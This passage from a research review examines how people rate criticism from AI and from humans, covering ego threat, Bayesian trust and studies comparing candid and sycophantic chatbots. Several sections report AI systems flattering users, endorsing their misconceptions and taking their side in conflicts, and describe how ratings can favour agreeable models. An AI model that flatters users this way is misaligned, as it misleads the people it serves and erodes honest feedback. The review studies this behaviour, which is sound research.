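The Bayesian defence of a low rating holds only under certain conditions. The author's confidence in her essay should also fall, from 80% to 53% in the example. If she thinks less of the critic but no less of her essay, she isn't following this calculation. The result also depends on what errors she expects from unreliable critics. If she believes that unreliable AI systems praise nine pieces of work in ten, whatever the quality, a negative verdict would raise her trust in the critic from 70% to 86%, and praise would lower it to 66%. Anyone who has heard that chatbots flatter their users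 has some reason to trust a chatbot's criticism more than its praise.

### Where the author's confidence came from

The calculation uses Bayes' rule to revise the author's 80% but doesn't test whether that starting figure was justified. Suppose her past grades and other people's comments justified only 60%. A negative verdict should then have lowered her trust in the critic from 70% to about 66%. Because she started from 80%, her trust fell to 55%. About 4 points of that 15-point fall are justified, and the other 11 come from overconfidence. If self-enhancement produced the overconfidence, her low rating is partly self-protective, even though she reasoned correctly once she opened the critique.

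Overconfidence can also come from using AI systems. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed mathematically that a Bayesian reasoner becomes more confident in a wrong idea when a chatbot picks examples to fit it and the reasoner treats them as independent evidence. They then asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. People often guess a rule such as "increases by 2", but the actual rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and an AI system gave them more sequences. When the sequences were random, 29.5% found the rule. With GPT-5.1's default behavior, only 5.9% did, and confidence rose about as much as it did with a version instructed to confirm people's guesses. A student who has spent a week drafting with a chatbot that tends to agree with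 her could be similarly overconfident when she gets her first honest critique, without any self-enhancement.

Researchers can also test for bias at the moment people judge a source. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the answer was too high or too low, from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and estimated how likely the message was to be true. As with the reader who starts at 50%, neither message gives a Bayesian any information about the source. But participants rated messages that suited their political party about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. They also trusted flattering messages more when the question was how well they had done compared with other people.

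That result is some of the best evidence that self-enhancement affects trust in a source, though the evidence is mixed. In later work, Thaler found the bias about performance only among men, while women on average behaved like Bayesians. Thaler also lists eight earlier experiments that tested whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Three found that they do, and five didn't.

Thaler's model also shows how reasonable doubt and self-protection can combine. Adapted to critiques, it is:

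log-odds of trust after = log-odds of trust before + log[P(verdict | reliable) / P(verdict | unreliable)] + φm

Here m measures how much the person would like this verdict to come from a reliable critic, and is negative for unwelcome verdicts. The susceptibility φ measures how much such wishes affect the person, and is zero for a Bayesian. In the example, the first two terms are 0.85 and −0.65, which give the 55% calculated earlier. If the author's trust fell to 45% instead, φm would be about −0.39. Self-enhancement can affect the result directly through φm and indirectly through the middle term, which depends on how good the author initially thought her work was. An experiment that starts everyone at 50% detects only the direct effect.

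### Evidence for and against each explanation

Several of these explanations may be true of the same rating, but each predicts something that the others don't require:

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The criticism is wrong or generic | Experts with no stake in the work reject it too | Authors give equally low ratings to criticisms that the experts confirm |
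| It misses the author's aim | Ratings rise when the critic knows the aim in advance | Ratings stay low even when the critic knows the aim and addresses it |
| The tone is disrespectful | Non-authors find it rude, and a polite version that states the same faults as plainly gets higher ratings | The polite version does no better |
| The author reasonably doubts the critic | Trust falls most among authors who were most confident, who also become less sure of their work | Authors who start at 50% still trust praise more than criticism |
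| Self-enhancement inflated the author's confidence | Her confidence exceeds what independent scores of her past work support, and no flattering feedback accounts for the excess | Her confidence matches those scores |

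## Judging whether AI criticism threatens people as human criticism does

Much of the evidence that criticism threatens people's self-image comes from experiments in which the critic seemed to be a person. In Swann and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the students thought someone was watching them through a one-way mirror. But the only reader of the student's scholarship essay is a chatbot. If criticism hurts because somebody now thinks less of us, the chatbot's criticism should hurt her less, and self-protection would be a weaker explanation for her thumbs-down.

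On one view, AI criticism threatens a student less than human criticism because a machine can't think less of her, won't mention her essay to her friends and has no say over her grades. On the opposing view, the content of the criticism is threatening enough by itself. If her essay contradicts itself, she has made a mistake she thought she was too good to make, whoever points it out. The mnemic neglect experiments fit this second view, since people forgot threatening feedback that supposedly came from a computerized test. AI criticism might even hurt more, because she could blame a human critic's bias or bad mood but has fewer excuses for dismissing a machine's criticism.

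Both views could be right about different parts of ego threat. The first is mostly about public image and the second about private self-esteem.

People may also give AI feedback lower ratings whatever it contains, and that isn't ego threat. To separate the two, a study needs praise as well as criticism from each source:

extra effect of a human critic = (praise − criticism, from a person) − (praise − criticism, from AI)

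Suppose people rate praise from a person 6 out of 7 and praise from an AI 5, but rate criticism from either one 3. The drop from praise to criticism is three points for the person and only two for the AI. Most of the studies below tested only criticism, so they can't measure this drop, though they can compare reactions such as shame and anger.

### Engineers reading reviews of their own code

For *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 software engineers about reviews of their own code. Two or three other participants had reviewed each engineer's code anonymously, and ChatGPT had reviewed it too.

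The engineers called some of the human reviews "brutal", "harsh" or "horrible". Thirteen said they dealt with their feelings about such reviews by talking to the reviewer, and eleven by telling themselves that the comments were about the code, not them. ChatGPT's reviews were much easier to handle emotionally but took more mental effort, because they were long and sometimes missed the context. A year later, the researchers showed 15 of the engineers new ChatGPT reviews, tailored to the format and tone each preferred, and these were easier to take in.

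ChatGPT was always polite and the human reviewers weren't, so politeness alone might explain the lower emotional strain. One engineer doubted that ChatGPT would ever be harsh. Another liked not having to worry about upsetting the reviewer in a discussion, but that has little to do with ego threat. The engineers also discussed the human reviews before ChatGPT's, so they may have been comparing ChatGPT with human reviews that had just annoyed them.

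### The same harsh words from a person and a program

Thuillard, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback*, kept the wording of the feedback the same whether it came from a human or a computer. They gave 89 students in Switzerland puzzles that each show three words, such as "home", "sea" and "stomach", and ask for a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "sick". Most of the puzzles were so hard that each was solved by fewer than one in ten people in a pilot, which made negative feedback believable.

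Five minutes after the test, some students got handwritten feedback from a supervisor they never saw. Others got a printout supposedly from deep-learning software, and a control group had a break. The researchers had written deliberately unpleasant feedback in advance, with phrases like "extremely low score". Both versions arrived on paper in the same kind of folder, so the students couldn't make excuses to the critic.

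- **Anger and mood:** Both versions made students angrier and put them in a worse mood than the break did, with no reliable difference between the two.
- **Fairness:** Students thought the software had treated them less fairly. The questions were really about respect, such as whether the source had been polite and treated them with dignity.
- **Distraction:** The supervisor's feedback was more distracting. This scale included feeling threatened and questioning one's abilities, so it comes closer to ego threat than its name suggests.
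- **Self-esteem:** Overall self-esteem was about the same in all three groups, but the researchers measured it only at the end, after several more tests.

The fairness result could matter a good deal for ratings. Thuillard and colleagues suggest that students may have protected their self-esteem by deciding that the feedback was unfair. A low rating would then be part of that defence, and wouldn't necessarily mean that their self-esteem had been damaged. A less psychological explanation they offer is that people don't expect a machine to insult them, so the software seemed rude for breaking that expectation, even though its words were the same.

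With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. It rules out a very large difference in anger between the two sources of criticism, but not a moderate one.

### Instant answers and slow ones

AI criticism usually arrives within seconds, while human criticism may take days. Anyone who compares the two as people normally receive them is therefore also comparing waiting times. A wait might help the author step back from the draft or give her time to dread the verdict. It can also make the critic seem more careful. Any of these effects could change her rating even if she doesn't care whether the critic is human.

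Thuillard and colleagues dealt with this by making everyone wait five minutes. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, went further and measured the effect of the wait itself. They had 148 people, all beginners or near-beginners, work through a tutorial on making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, following the same instructions each time and responding to the code each person had submitted. Only the label and the wait differed:

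| Group | Supposed source | Wait | Average helpfulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant AI | AI | 5 seconds | 4.09 |
| Delayed AI | AI | 60 seconds | 4.21 |
| Delayed human | Human teaching assistant | 60 seconds | 4.44 |

The first two rows differ only in the wait, and the last two only in the label. Comparing instant AI with a slower human would have shown a gap of 0.35 points, of which 0.12 is associated with the wait and 0.23 with the label, although none of these differences is statistically reliable. The groups also didn't differ in how much they felt that someone would judge their work, which doesn't fit well with the view that criticism is threatening because it comes from a human reader.

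The wait did affect the work. People who waited 60 seconds for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than people who got it after 5 seconds, by about 0.55 standard deviations. Researchers comparing instant AI feedback with delayed human feedback could easily have credited that improvement to the human.

The 4.44 average should be read with some caution because it leaves out 23 of the 50 people told that a teaching assistant had written their feedback, who didn't believe it. Dropping them partly undoes the random assignment, because people who accept such a label may also give more generous ratings. The believers and disbelievers had similar experience and similar attitudes to AI beforehand, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out other differences. The disbelievers also wrote simpler programs than people who knew their feedback came from AI, so a human label can backfire when people don't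 believe it.

The feedback was gentle, too. It mixed encouragement with specific corrections, like pointing out that all three corners of a triangle were in the same place. Morris and Maes asked people how helpful the criticism was, but it probably didn't hurt much, since few people's self-image depends on getting their first triangle right. Thuillard and colleagues did use criticism that hurt, but they didn't ask how helpful it was.

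### Less shame, less confidence

Some of the clearest differences between AI and human criticism come from workplace research. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 772 employees. In the third, which is the closest to criticism of real work, 272 people in China came up with ideas for a coffee area at an invented company and then received a made-up ranking that placed their ideas in the bottom 30%. About half received it from a fictional "Manager Wang" and the rest from the company's AI system.

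| Average score (1–5) | Criticism from the manager | Criticism from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 3.04 | 2.67 |
| Confidence in one's creative ability | 2.83 | 2.46 |

People felt less ashamed when the criticism came from AI, but also less confident in their ability. Each difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. In the other two experiments, people in China and the United States imagined getting a bad performance report, and the pattern was the same. Li and colleagues think a manager's criticism feels more personal, while AI criticism seems more objective and so makes people doubt themselves more. These results support the first view for shame and the second for confidence.

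None of the three experiments included a group that got no criticism, so they can't show how much confidence people lost in total. The AI system also belonged to the employer, and participants may have assumed that a manager would see its report. Criticism from a private chatbot might cause even less shame.

The difference in shame may not last. Before the creative task, everyone took a quiz about AI and got a made-up result. Among people told they had beaten only 10% of others, the manager's criticism caused more shame than the AI's (3.15 against 2.50). Among those told they had beaten 90%, the two caused nearly equal shame (2.93 and 2.82), but the AI's criticism left people much less confident than the manager's did. A flattering quiz result could have changed people's mood as well as how much they thought they knew about AI, but one of the experiments with imagined scenarios asked people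 how much they knew and had similar results. If people take AI's opinion more seriously as they learn about it, its criticism could become more shaming as AI becomes more familiar.

### Remembering criticism from a machine

In *To learn or not learn from AI?*, Turel (2025) measured memory instead of ratings. Four preregistered experiments with 1,766 people varied whether feedback came from AI or a human and whether it was positive or negative, then tested how well people recalled new insights. People recalled the insights better after negative feedback from AI than after negative feedback from a human, but the source made no difference when the feedback was positive.

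The difference appeared only with negative feedback, so a general liking for AI can't easily explain it. Lower threat could, if people take in more criticism when they feel less need to defend themselves. But AI criticism didn't remove the threat. People still showed mnemic neglect, and both anger and lower momentary self-esteem helped account statistically for the effects of negative AI feedback.

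Such a mediation analysis can't prove that bruised self-esteem or anger caused the differences in memory, since something else might have affected both the feelings and recall. Better recall also doesn't imply a higher rating. An author might remember an AI system's criticism in detail because it annoyed her, and give it a thumbs-down for the same reason.

### Imagined criticism

In the remaining experiments, people read a short scenario, or vignette, and reported how they or someone else would react. This makes it easy to vary only the source of the criticism. But no one's own work is being criticized, and people may report how they think people should feel about a boss or a machine.

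*Shame or Anger?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 265 employees in China read about a worker who gets a bad evaluation from either a manager or an AI system. The employees expected the worker to feel more shame with the manager (3.57 against 2.88 out of 5) and slightly more anger with the AI (2.25 against 2.05). Based on the averages and spreads, the differences are about 0.9 and 0.3 standard deviations. The paper's effect sizes, 0.777 and 0.762, appear to be the standard deviations themselves, and they make the difference in anger look much bigger than it is. Thuillard and colleagues found no difference in anger among students who had actually taken a test, so the evidence that AI criticism causes more anger is weak.

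*Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* (Hein, Cecil and Lermer, 2024) tested praise as well as criticism, so its results can go into the formula above. In two German studies, with 263 and 449 people, participants imagined getting praise or criticism from a supervisor or an AI system and rated the feedback's accuracy. Overall, AI feedback scored about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale, though in the first study the difference was reliable only without a few outliers.

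In the first study, whether the feedback was praise or criticism affected judgements of its accuracy by 0.88 points more when the critic was human. People trusted praise more from a human, but found criticism slightly more accurate when it came from AI. In the second study, a direct repeat with more people, the figure was −0.07, practically zero. The second study deserves more weight because it was larger, and it showed no sign that the verdict affected judgements of accuracy more when the critic was human.

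AI feedback can also feel worse because of what it suggests about the person who passes it on. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (Marót, Palcsó and Szabó, 2026), 192 Hungarian employees imagined getting the same mildly critical review from a manager. When the manager had passed on AI-written text unchanged, people expected to feel worse than when the manager had written it (3.86 against 4.76 out of 7), and they expected more damage to their relationship with the manager. They didn't expect to dwell on the review more. They may well have minded that the manager couldn't be bothered to write to them, which wouldn't apply to someone who had asked a chatbot for its opinion.

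Asking an AI for criticism could itself be threatening. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 761 American workers imagine getting help with a presentation from a colleague or from ChatGPT. When the workers imagined having asked for the help, it seemed more threatening to their sense of competence if it came from ChatGPT than from a colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague feels like a normal exchange of favours, while asking a machine doesn't. They studied help rather than criticism, but asking for a critique is also asking for help.

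### Which reactions need a human audience

| Reaction | AI compared with a person | Does it seem to need a human audience? |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | Weaker in all four experiments that measured it | Partly |
| Worry about the relationship with the critic | Weaker in the code review interviews | Yes |
| Dwelling on the criticism | Less distracting after a real test, no different in an imagined review | Unclear |
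| Anger and low mood | About equal after a real test | No |
| Loss of confidence | Greater in all three experiments that measured it | No |
| Forgetting threatening information | Still happens with AI | No |

People who got criticism from AI in the coffee-area experiment still reported some shame, averaging 2.67 on a scale where 1 means no shame at all.

A nonhuman audience may also cause shame. Hein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people retaliated more against negative feedback from a humanlike robot than from a less humanlike one. A chatbot that talks warmly and remembers last week's draft might therefore cause more shame than AX-300 would. The student also has a human audience if their teacher can read the conversation.

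Less shame should lead people to rate AI criticism more favorably, while a greater loss of confidence or a sense of disrespect should lead them to rate it more harshly. People can also be blunt more easily with a machine. The student might soften her rating of a tutor's critique to avoid hurting the tutor's feelings, but she has no such reason with a chatbot. So even if she rates the chatbot lower, its criticism may not have hurt her more than the tutor's did.

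## How people have rated AI criticism so far

A chatbot's criticism may cause the student less shame than her tutor's would, but we can't infer from that how she will rate it. The most useful evidence would be people's ratings of AI criticism of their own work, but there is little of it. Most participants in the studies below were discussing politics or a quarrel rather than getting feedback on their own work.

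### Lower ratings for a candid assistant

Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compares four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their instructions:

- The candid version had to judge claims on their merits, point out mistakes and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change.
- The default version had no extra instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic version had to agree first and raise any concerns gently.
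- The strongly sycophantic version could never tell users they were wrong, and had to back down if they objected.

In the first of two studies, 200 people in the United States each talked to one version of the AI about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The conversations averaged about three and a half exchanges. Afterwards, people rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the AI had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they were satisfied with the conversation and that they trusted the AI's information and reasoning.

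| Rating (1–5) | Average for the candid version | Difference from the default | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | −0.78 | −1.03 to −0.53 |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | −0.64 | −0.90 to −0.39 |
| Trust | 3.73 | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

The differences control for the topic and for people's initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with it. All three averages are above the midpoint of 3, so people generally thought the candid version was respectful and trustworthy, but less so than the default. If a developer trained on comparisons, those above-midpoint ratings would not help the candid version, because only the gap between two responses counts.

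The two sycophantic versions didn't get reliably better ratings than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default was already very agreeable, and their benchmark tests support this. Ratings also had little room to rise, since the strongly sycophantic version averaged 4.47 out of 5 for respect. On this evidence, a developer would gain little approval by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering but could lose a fair amount by making it more candid.

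People changed their answer in about 37% of conversations, whether they talked to the candid version of the chatbot or one of the other three. They became less confident in 14% of conversations with the candid version, compared with 4% for the default, but the differences among the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Losing some confidence in an opinion may be good, but people who value certainty might not reward the chatbot for it.

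These ratings are only indirect evidence about critiques of people's work, because the AI challenged opinions rather than anything people had made. There is no agreed answer to whether a four-day week should be standard, so we can't tell whether people marked down valid objections. The lower trust could also be reasonable doubt, since people already had opinions on these topics.

### Tone and disagreement

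Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people minded the disagreement or the way the AI expressed it, because their instructions to the AI changed both. They told the candid version to be respectful, but also to skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while they told the sycophantic versions to be warm. Someone who found the candid version brusque would have given it the same low rating as someone who hated being contradicted.

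One experiment with a candid but friendlier chatbot had a different result. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 machine-learning novices to improve two programs, each containing four planted mistakes. Each participant used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4.1, and a separate model with access to the solutions identified the participant's mistaken beliefs for them. One chatbot endorsed those beliefs, and the other corrected them with phrases like "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". The researchers designed the two to behave alike when a participant had no misconceptions.

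With the agreeable chatbot, participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. But they rated the two chatbots equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

Correcting people didn't noticeably hurt the candid chatbot's ratings. Its friendly phrasing may have helped, but the situation was also less threatening than a critique of one's own work, because participants were guessing about bugs in programs the researchers had written. With 24 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations.

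This is one of the few studies in which the researchers knew which advice was right, and the participants' ratings didn't reflect it. That is also worrying because a developer who trained on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that helped. Novices who can't tell good advice from bad will rate both the same, so ego threat isn't needed to explain the equal ratings.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied tone separately from agreement, making some AI responses warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. In their experiments, 2,405 people read or received AI responses about conflicts with other people. People trusted and preferred the AI that took their side, and this held after the researchers accounted for style. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that style had no significant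 effect on how people judged their own fault or on their willingness to resolve the conflict, though it had a moderate effect on their moral trust in the AI. Rudeness is also unlikely to explain the preference. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the critical AI to stay polite in the experiments with written scenarios.

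So tone can't be the whole explanation, at least for conflicts. But a response can sound like a machine without being blunt, and a polite response can still open with the worst fault. Understanding the student's case would require comparing two critiques that name the same faults equally clearly, one gently and one bluntly, and none of these experiments included that comparison.

### Ratings from authors

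Naveed and Fain's second study came close to supplying the missing ratings for everyday writing. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft without help, then got feedback from one of the four versions at least twice and revised the draft. The AI could point out problems but couldn't rewrite the email. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't told which version had given the feedback, scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5.

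| Version | Words added | Extent of revision (edit distance) | Gain in quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 14.7 | 0.267 | 0.34 |
| Default | 8.9 | 0.226 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.194 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.234 | 0.24 |

Naveed and Fain report no ratings of the feedback from this study. The drops of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.52 all come from the conversations about opinions, so they don't measure the effect of criticizing someone's email.

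The only reliable difference between versions was that people who got candid feedback added about eight more words than those who got mildly sycophantic feedback. The quality of the final emails didn't differ reliably. After adjusting for first-draft quality, emails written with the candid version scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the default (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18), so a large benefit or harm is unlikely.

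That doesn't show that candour is useless to writers. Almost two-thirds of the participants called their English advanced, and a complaint about headphones is easy to write, so there may not have been much to fix. A scholarship essay that contradicted itself would have been a harder test. All four versions also had the same extra instructions for this task, which allowed them to identify problems with clarity, organization and tone. This may have made the sycophantic versions more critical than they had been in the conversations about opinions.

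In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a review system they built on Anthropic's Claude models. It makes three passes over a paper and writes the review on the third. In 38 sessions, researchers submitted their own manuscripts and rated the reviews. On five-point scales, the reviews averaged 3.70 for helpfulness, 4.25 for overall benefit and 4.04 for how much they would improve the manuscript.

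Authors could also give each comment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to show whether they agreed with it:

| Part of the review | Comments with a reaction | Author agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 90 | 92% |
| Questions | 68 | 79% |
| To-do list | 107 | 78% |
| Weaknesses | 82 | 68% |

Authors agreed with praise much more often than with criticism. But we can't tell why from these ratings, because no one without a stake in the papers judged the same comments. Teo and colleagues point out that strengths are also easier to identify correctly, since authors usually state them in the paper. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists found 82% to 86% of AI criticisms correct and clear. If the same had been true here, then for every 100 criticisms, authors would have rejected at least 14 that were valid.

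There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. The system used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than those the scientists judged. It read only the main text and relied on a smaller model's summary of the appendix, so it could easily complain that something was missing when it was there. Authors would recognize such mistakes. They also rated the accuracy of the weaknesses section at least one point above neutral on average, so they weren't dismissing all of the criticism.

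Wording might affect whether authors agree with a criticism. The to-do list presented faults as tasks, and authors agreed with 78% of its comments, ten percentage points more than for weaknesses. A difference that size could be due to chance with so few comments, especially since several came from the same review. The two sections may also have covered different faults.

### Harsh and frequent criticism

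Teo and colleagues also asked authors how critical the review was, on a scale where 3 meant "balanced". Authors who rated a review as more critical tended to find it less helpful (correlation −0.29) and to be less willing to use the system again (correlation −0.31).

The correlation of −0.29 is weak, with differences in criticality accounting for about 8% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. With 38 sessions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to just above zero. This evidence is too weak to support Teo and colleagues' claim that users find a more critical system "significantly less helpful".

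The direction of cause and effect isn't clear either. Authors supplied both ratings, so someone who found a review useless might have called it nitpicking for that reason. Weak papers could also have received harsher reviews and left their authors more disappointed. Few reviews can have been very harsh, because the average criticality score was 2.88 and the system was instructed to act as "a caring mentor". The correlation is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if a system were much harsher.

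The number of criticisms may matter as well as their severity. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 94 novice counsellors practised by text with simulated patients. About half, chosen at random, also got AI feedback on their messages. For each message, the system named strengths or things to improve, explained the improvement and offered an alternative.

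Counsellors gave the AI's feedback an average of 4.1 out of 5 for being constructive and helpful. 76% rated it favourably, and 84% were comfortable getting feedback from an AI. But one counsellor, whom the system had corrected on six out of seven messages, said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Another was upset because the feedback kept repeating the same point.

The researchers analysed the sessions of 16 counsellors and chose half of them from those who had rated the feedback 3 or lower. The complaints therefore come from a group in which dissatisfied people were overrepresented, and we can't tell from two quotations how common discouragement was. Someone looking only at the average of 4.1 could still easily miss that some counsellors were discouraged.

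The counsellor with six corrections also said the feedback had helped when the conversation was going in circles, and called the AI's alternative to one message more "well-rounded". But the counsellor felt the original message was authentic and worried about becoming a "generic text counselor". This is close to the crossfire that Swann and colleagues found. A thumbs-down from this counsellor would have been poor evidence of whether the feedback was right.

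Other complaints were about the content of the feedback and had little to do with threat. One counsellor rejected a comment that they had made assumptions about a patient's feelings, because the patient had stated them outright. Another noticed that one piece of feedback contradicted the next. A third had asked an indirect question on purpose, so that the patient would bring up drugs first. Software developers gave similar reasons for rejecting AI comments on their code.

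On average, the criticism seems to have worked. The share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among counsellors who practised without feedback and rose by 5.4 points among those who received it. The 5.4-point rise isn't statistically reliable by itself, but the 15-point difference between the groups is reliable. The feedback also didn't leave counsellors reliably less confident than practice alone did. That is more encouraging than the workplace experiments, in which AI criticism lowered employees' confidence more than a manager's criticism did. However, those employees received a bad ranking, while the counsellors received advice they could use in their next message.

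### Criticism of conduct and opinions

The strongest evidence that people prefer agreeable AI concerns how they behaved in conflicts. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives detailed results for two. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, in the position of the person whom users had voted to be in the wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds.

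| Effect of an AI that took the person's side (1–7 scales) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined conflicts, they rated responses higher when these contradicted the Reddit voters' judgement. A Reddit vote is a rough standard of validity, but it is independent of the person being judged. The experiment with real conflicts had no such standard, and some participants may well have been in the right.

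If ego threat were the main cause, we might expect the preference for agreement to be stronger when people's own conduct was in question. It wasn't, although the two estimates are uncertain enough that either could be the larger. This is a very rough substitute for comparing authors with non-authors. People in the first experiment rated the response from the point of view of the person at fault, so they may have felt some stake in it. They also read a single response about a dispute that voters had already settled, while the other participants had a whole conversation about a milder conflict. Still, the result suggests that researchers should check whether bystanders share a preference for agreement before attributing it to self-protection.

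These effects probably run in the same direction for criticism of work, because an AI that finds nothing wrong gives people less reason to revise a draft, just as it gives them less reason to repair a friendship. The size of the effects may differ. Being told that you treated a friend badly concerns your character, so it should threaten most people more than being told that an email is unclear. But people who ask for a critique of their work have usually asked to hear about faults, while people describing a quarrel may mainly want sympathy.

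In the conversations, the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. Participants saw only one kind of response, so nothing showed them what was missing. The student would be in the same position if she saw only the response that praised her.

Research on political opinions is less closely related to criticism of people's work. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the first experiment, which was about gun control. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views, some talked to one that questioned them, and a control group chatted about owning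 cats and dogs.

People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and consistently chose to talk to them. Talking to these chatbots made people more extreme and more certain of their views, while talking to the disagreeable ones made people less so. Rathje and colleagues attributed the enjoyment to validation and the added certainty to one-sided facts. If the same is true of critiques, a warm response that also gives the arguments against a piece of work might keep most of the enjoyment without making the author overconfident.

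The agreeable chatbots also increased people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This finding probably transfers best, because it links agreement with how people see themselves in general. A chatbot that praises the student's essay may make her think she is cleverer, as well as a better writer. That could make her more likely to doubt the next critic who disagrees.

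The ratings of the disagreeable chatbots are less useful for predicting how people would rate criticism of their work. The researchers told those chatbots to challenge people's beliefs whatever they were, but a critic should find more faults in a bad essay than in a good one. Participants called the disagreeable chatbots highly biased, which had some basis given those instructions. They also called the agreeable chatbots unbiased, which is harder to justify because those chatbots were presenting one-sided facts.

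### Evidence by kind of work

| What the AI responded to | Ratings so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | None from Naveed and Fain's email study, which measured revisions and quality | Ratings of candid feedback on people's own drafts |
| Research papers | Authors agreed with 68% of weaknesses and 92% of strengths in the study by Teo and colleagues | An independent check of the weaknesses they rejected |
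| Code | Novices rated corrective and agreeable chatbots equally in the study by Bo and colleagues; beginners gave gentle feedback on their own programs more than 4 out of 5 in Morris and Maes's experiment | Ratings of serious criticism from programmers who care about their code |
| Counselling practice | An average of 4.1 out of 5 in the study by Louie and colleagues, with some discouragement | Ratings of feedback that makes the same points less often |
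| Plans | None | Ratings of any real critique of a person's own plan |
| Reasoning | None for arguments with demonstrable flaws; people preferred agreement about political opinions in the study by Rathje and colleagues | Ratings of criticism of a faulty proof or argument |
| Conduct | Agreement raised quality ratings by about half a point out of 7 in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues | Ratings from bystanders with no stake in the conflict |

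The nearest evidence on plans is the coffee-area experiment, which measured shame and confidence after a made-up ranking. A real plan would be a better test, especially if some of its faults were easy to check and others were matters of opinion.

The gap for reasoning is more surprising, because reasoning is where researchers could most easily check whether a critique is correct. They could ask people to write short proofs, have software or a careful reader find the invalid steps, and then see how the writers rated a critique that pointed them out. A writer who gave that critique a low rating couldn't plausibly say it was wrong, although she might still object to its tone or find it useless. For any kind of work, researchers would also need ratings of the same critique from people who hadn't done the work, and none of the studies in the table collected them.

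## Designing a study that separates self-protection from accuracy

The best existing model for a study of AI critiques is *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), which collected ratings of the same human-written criticism from the people whose work was criticized and from others. In the study, 7,740 volunteers scored reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. The volunteers included the papers' authors, other reviewers of the same papers, the senior reviewers who oversee the process, and outside experts.

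### Matched reviews at NeurIPS

Authors gave higher scores to more favourable reviews of their papers, while the other groups showed no strong trend. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern among authors but couldn't rule out that the favourable reviews were simply better. Goldberg and colleagues dealt with this by matching pairs of reviews, one recommending that the conference accept the paper and one recommending that it reject it. Each pair had to meet three conditions:

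- The same author had scored both reviews, and both were about the same paper. A harsh scorer or a weak paper therefore affects both scores.
- The longer review was at most one and a half times as long as the shorter one.
- At least two non-authors had scored each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were within one point of each other.

This left 418 pairs. The probability that the author scored the accepting review higher in a randomly chosen pair is 0.82, counting each tie as half, where 0.5 would mean no preference. On the seven-point scale, the accepting review scored 1.41 points higher on average.

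In a separate randomised trial, Goldberg and colleagues tested whether people reward length for its own sake. They padded ten reviews with repeated summaries, filler sentences and text copied from the papers' abstracts, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Then 458 people who hadn't handled these papers each scored either an original or a padded review. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73.

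| What people scored | How much higher authors scored accepting reviews | How much higher non-authors scored padded reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Understanding of the paper (5-point scale) | 1.12 | 0.25 |
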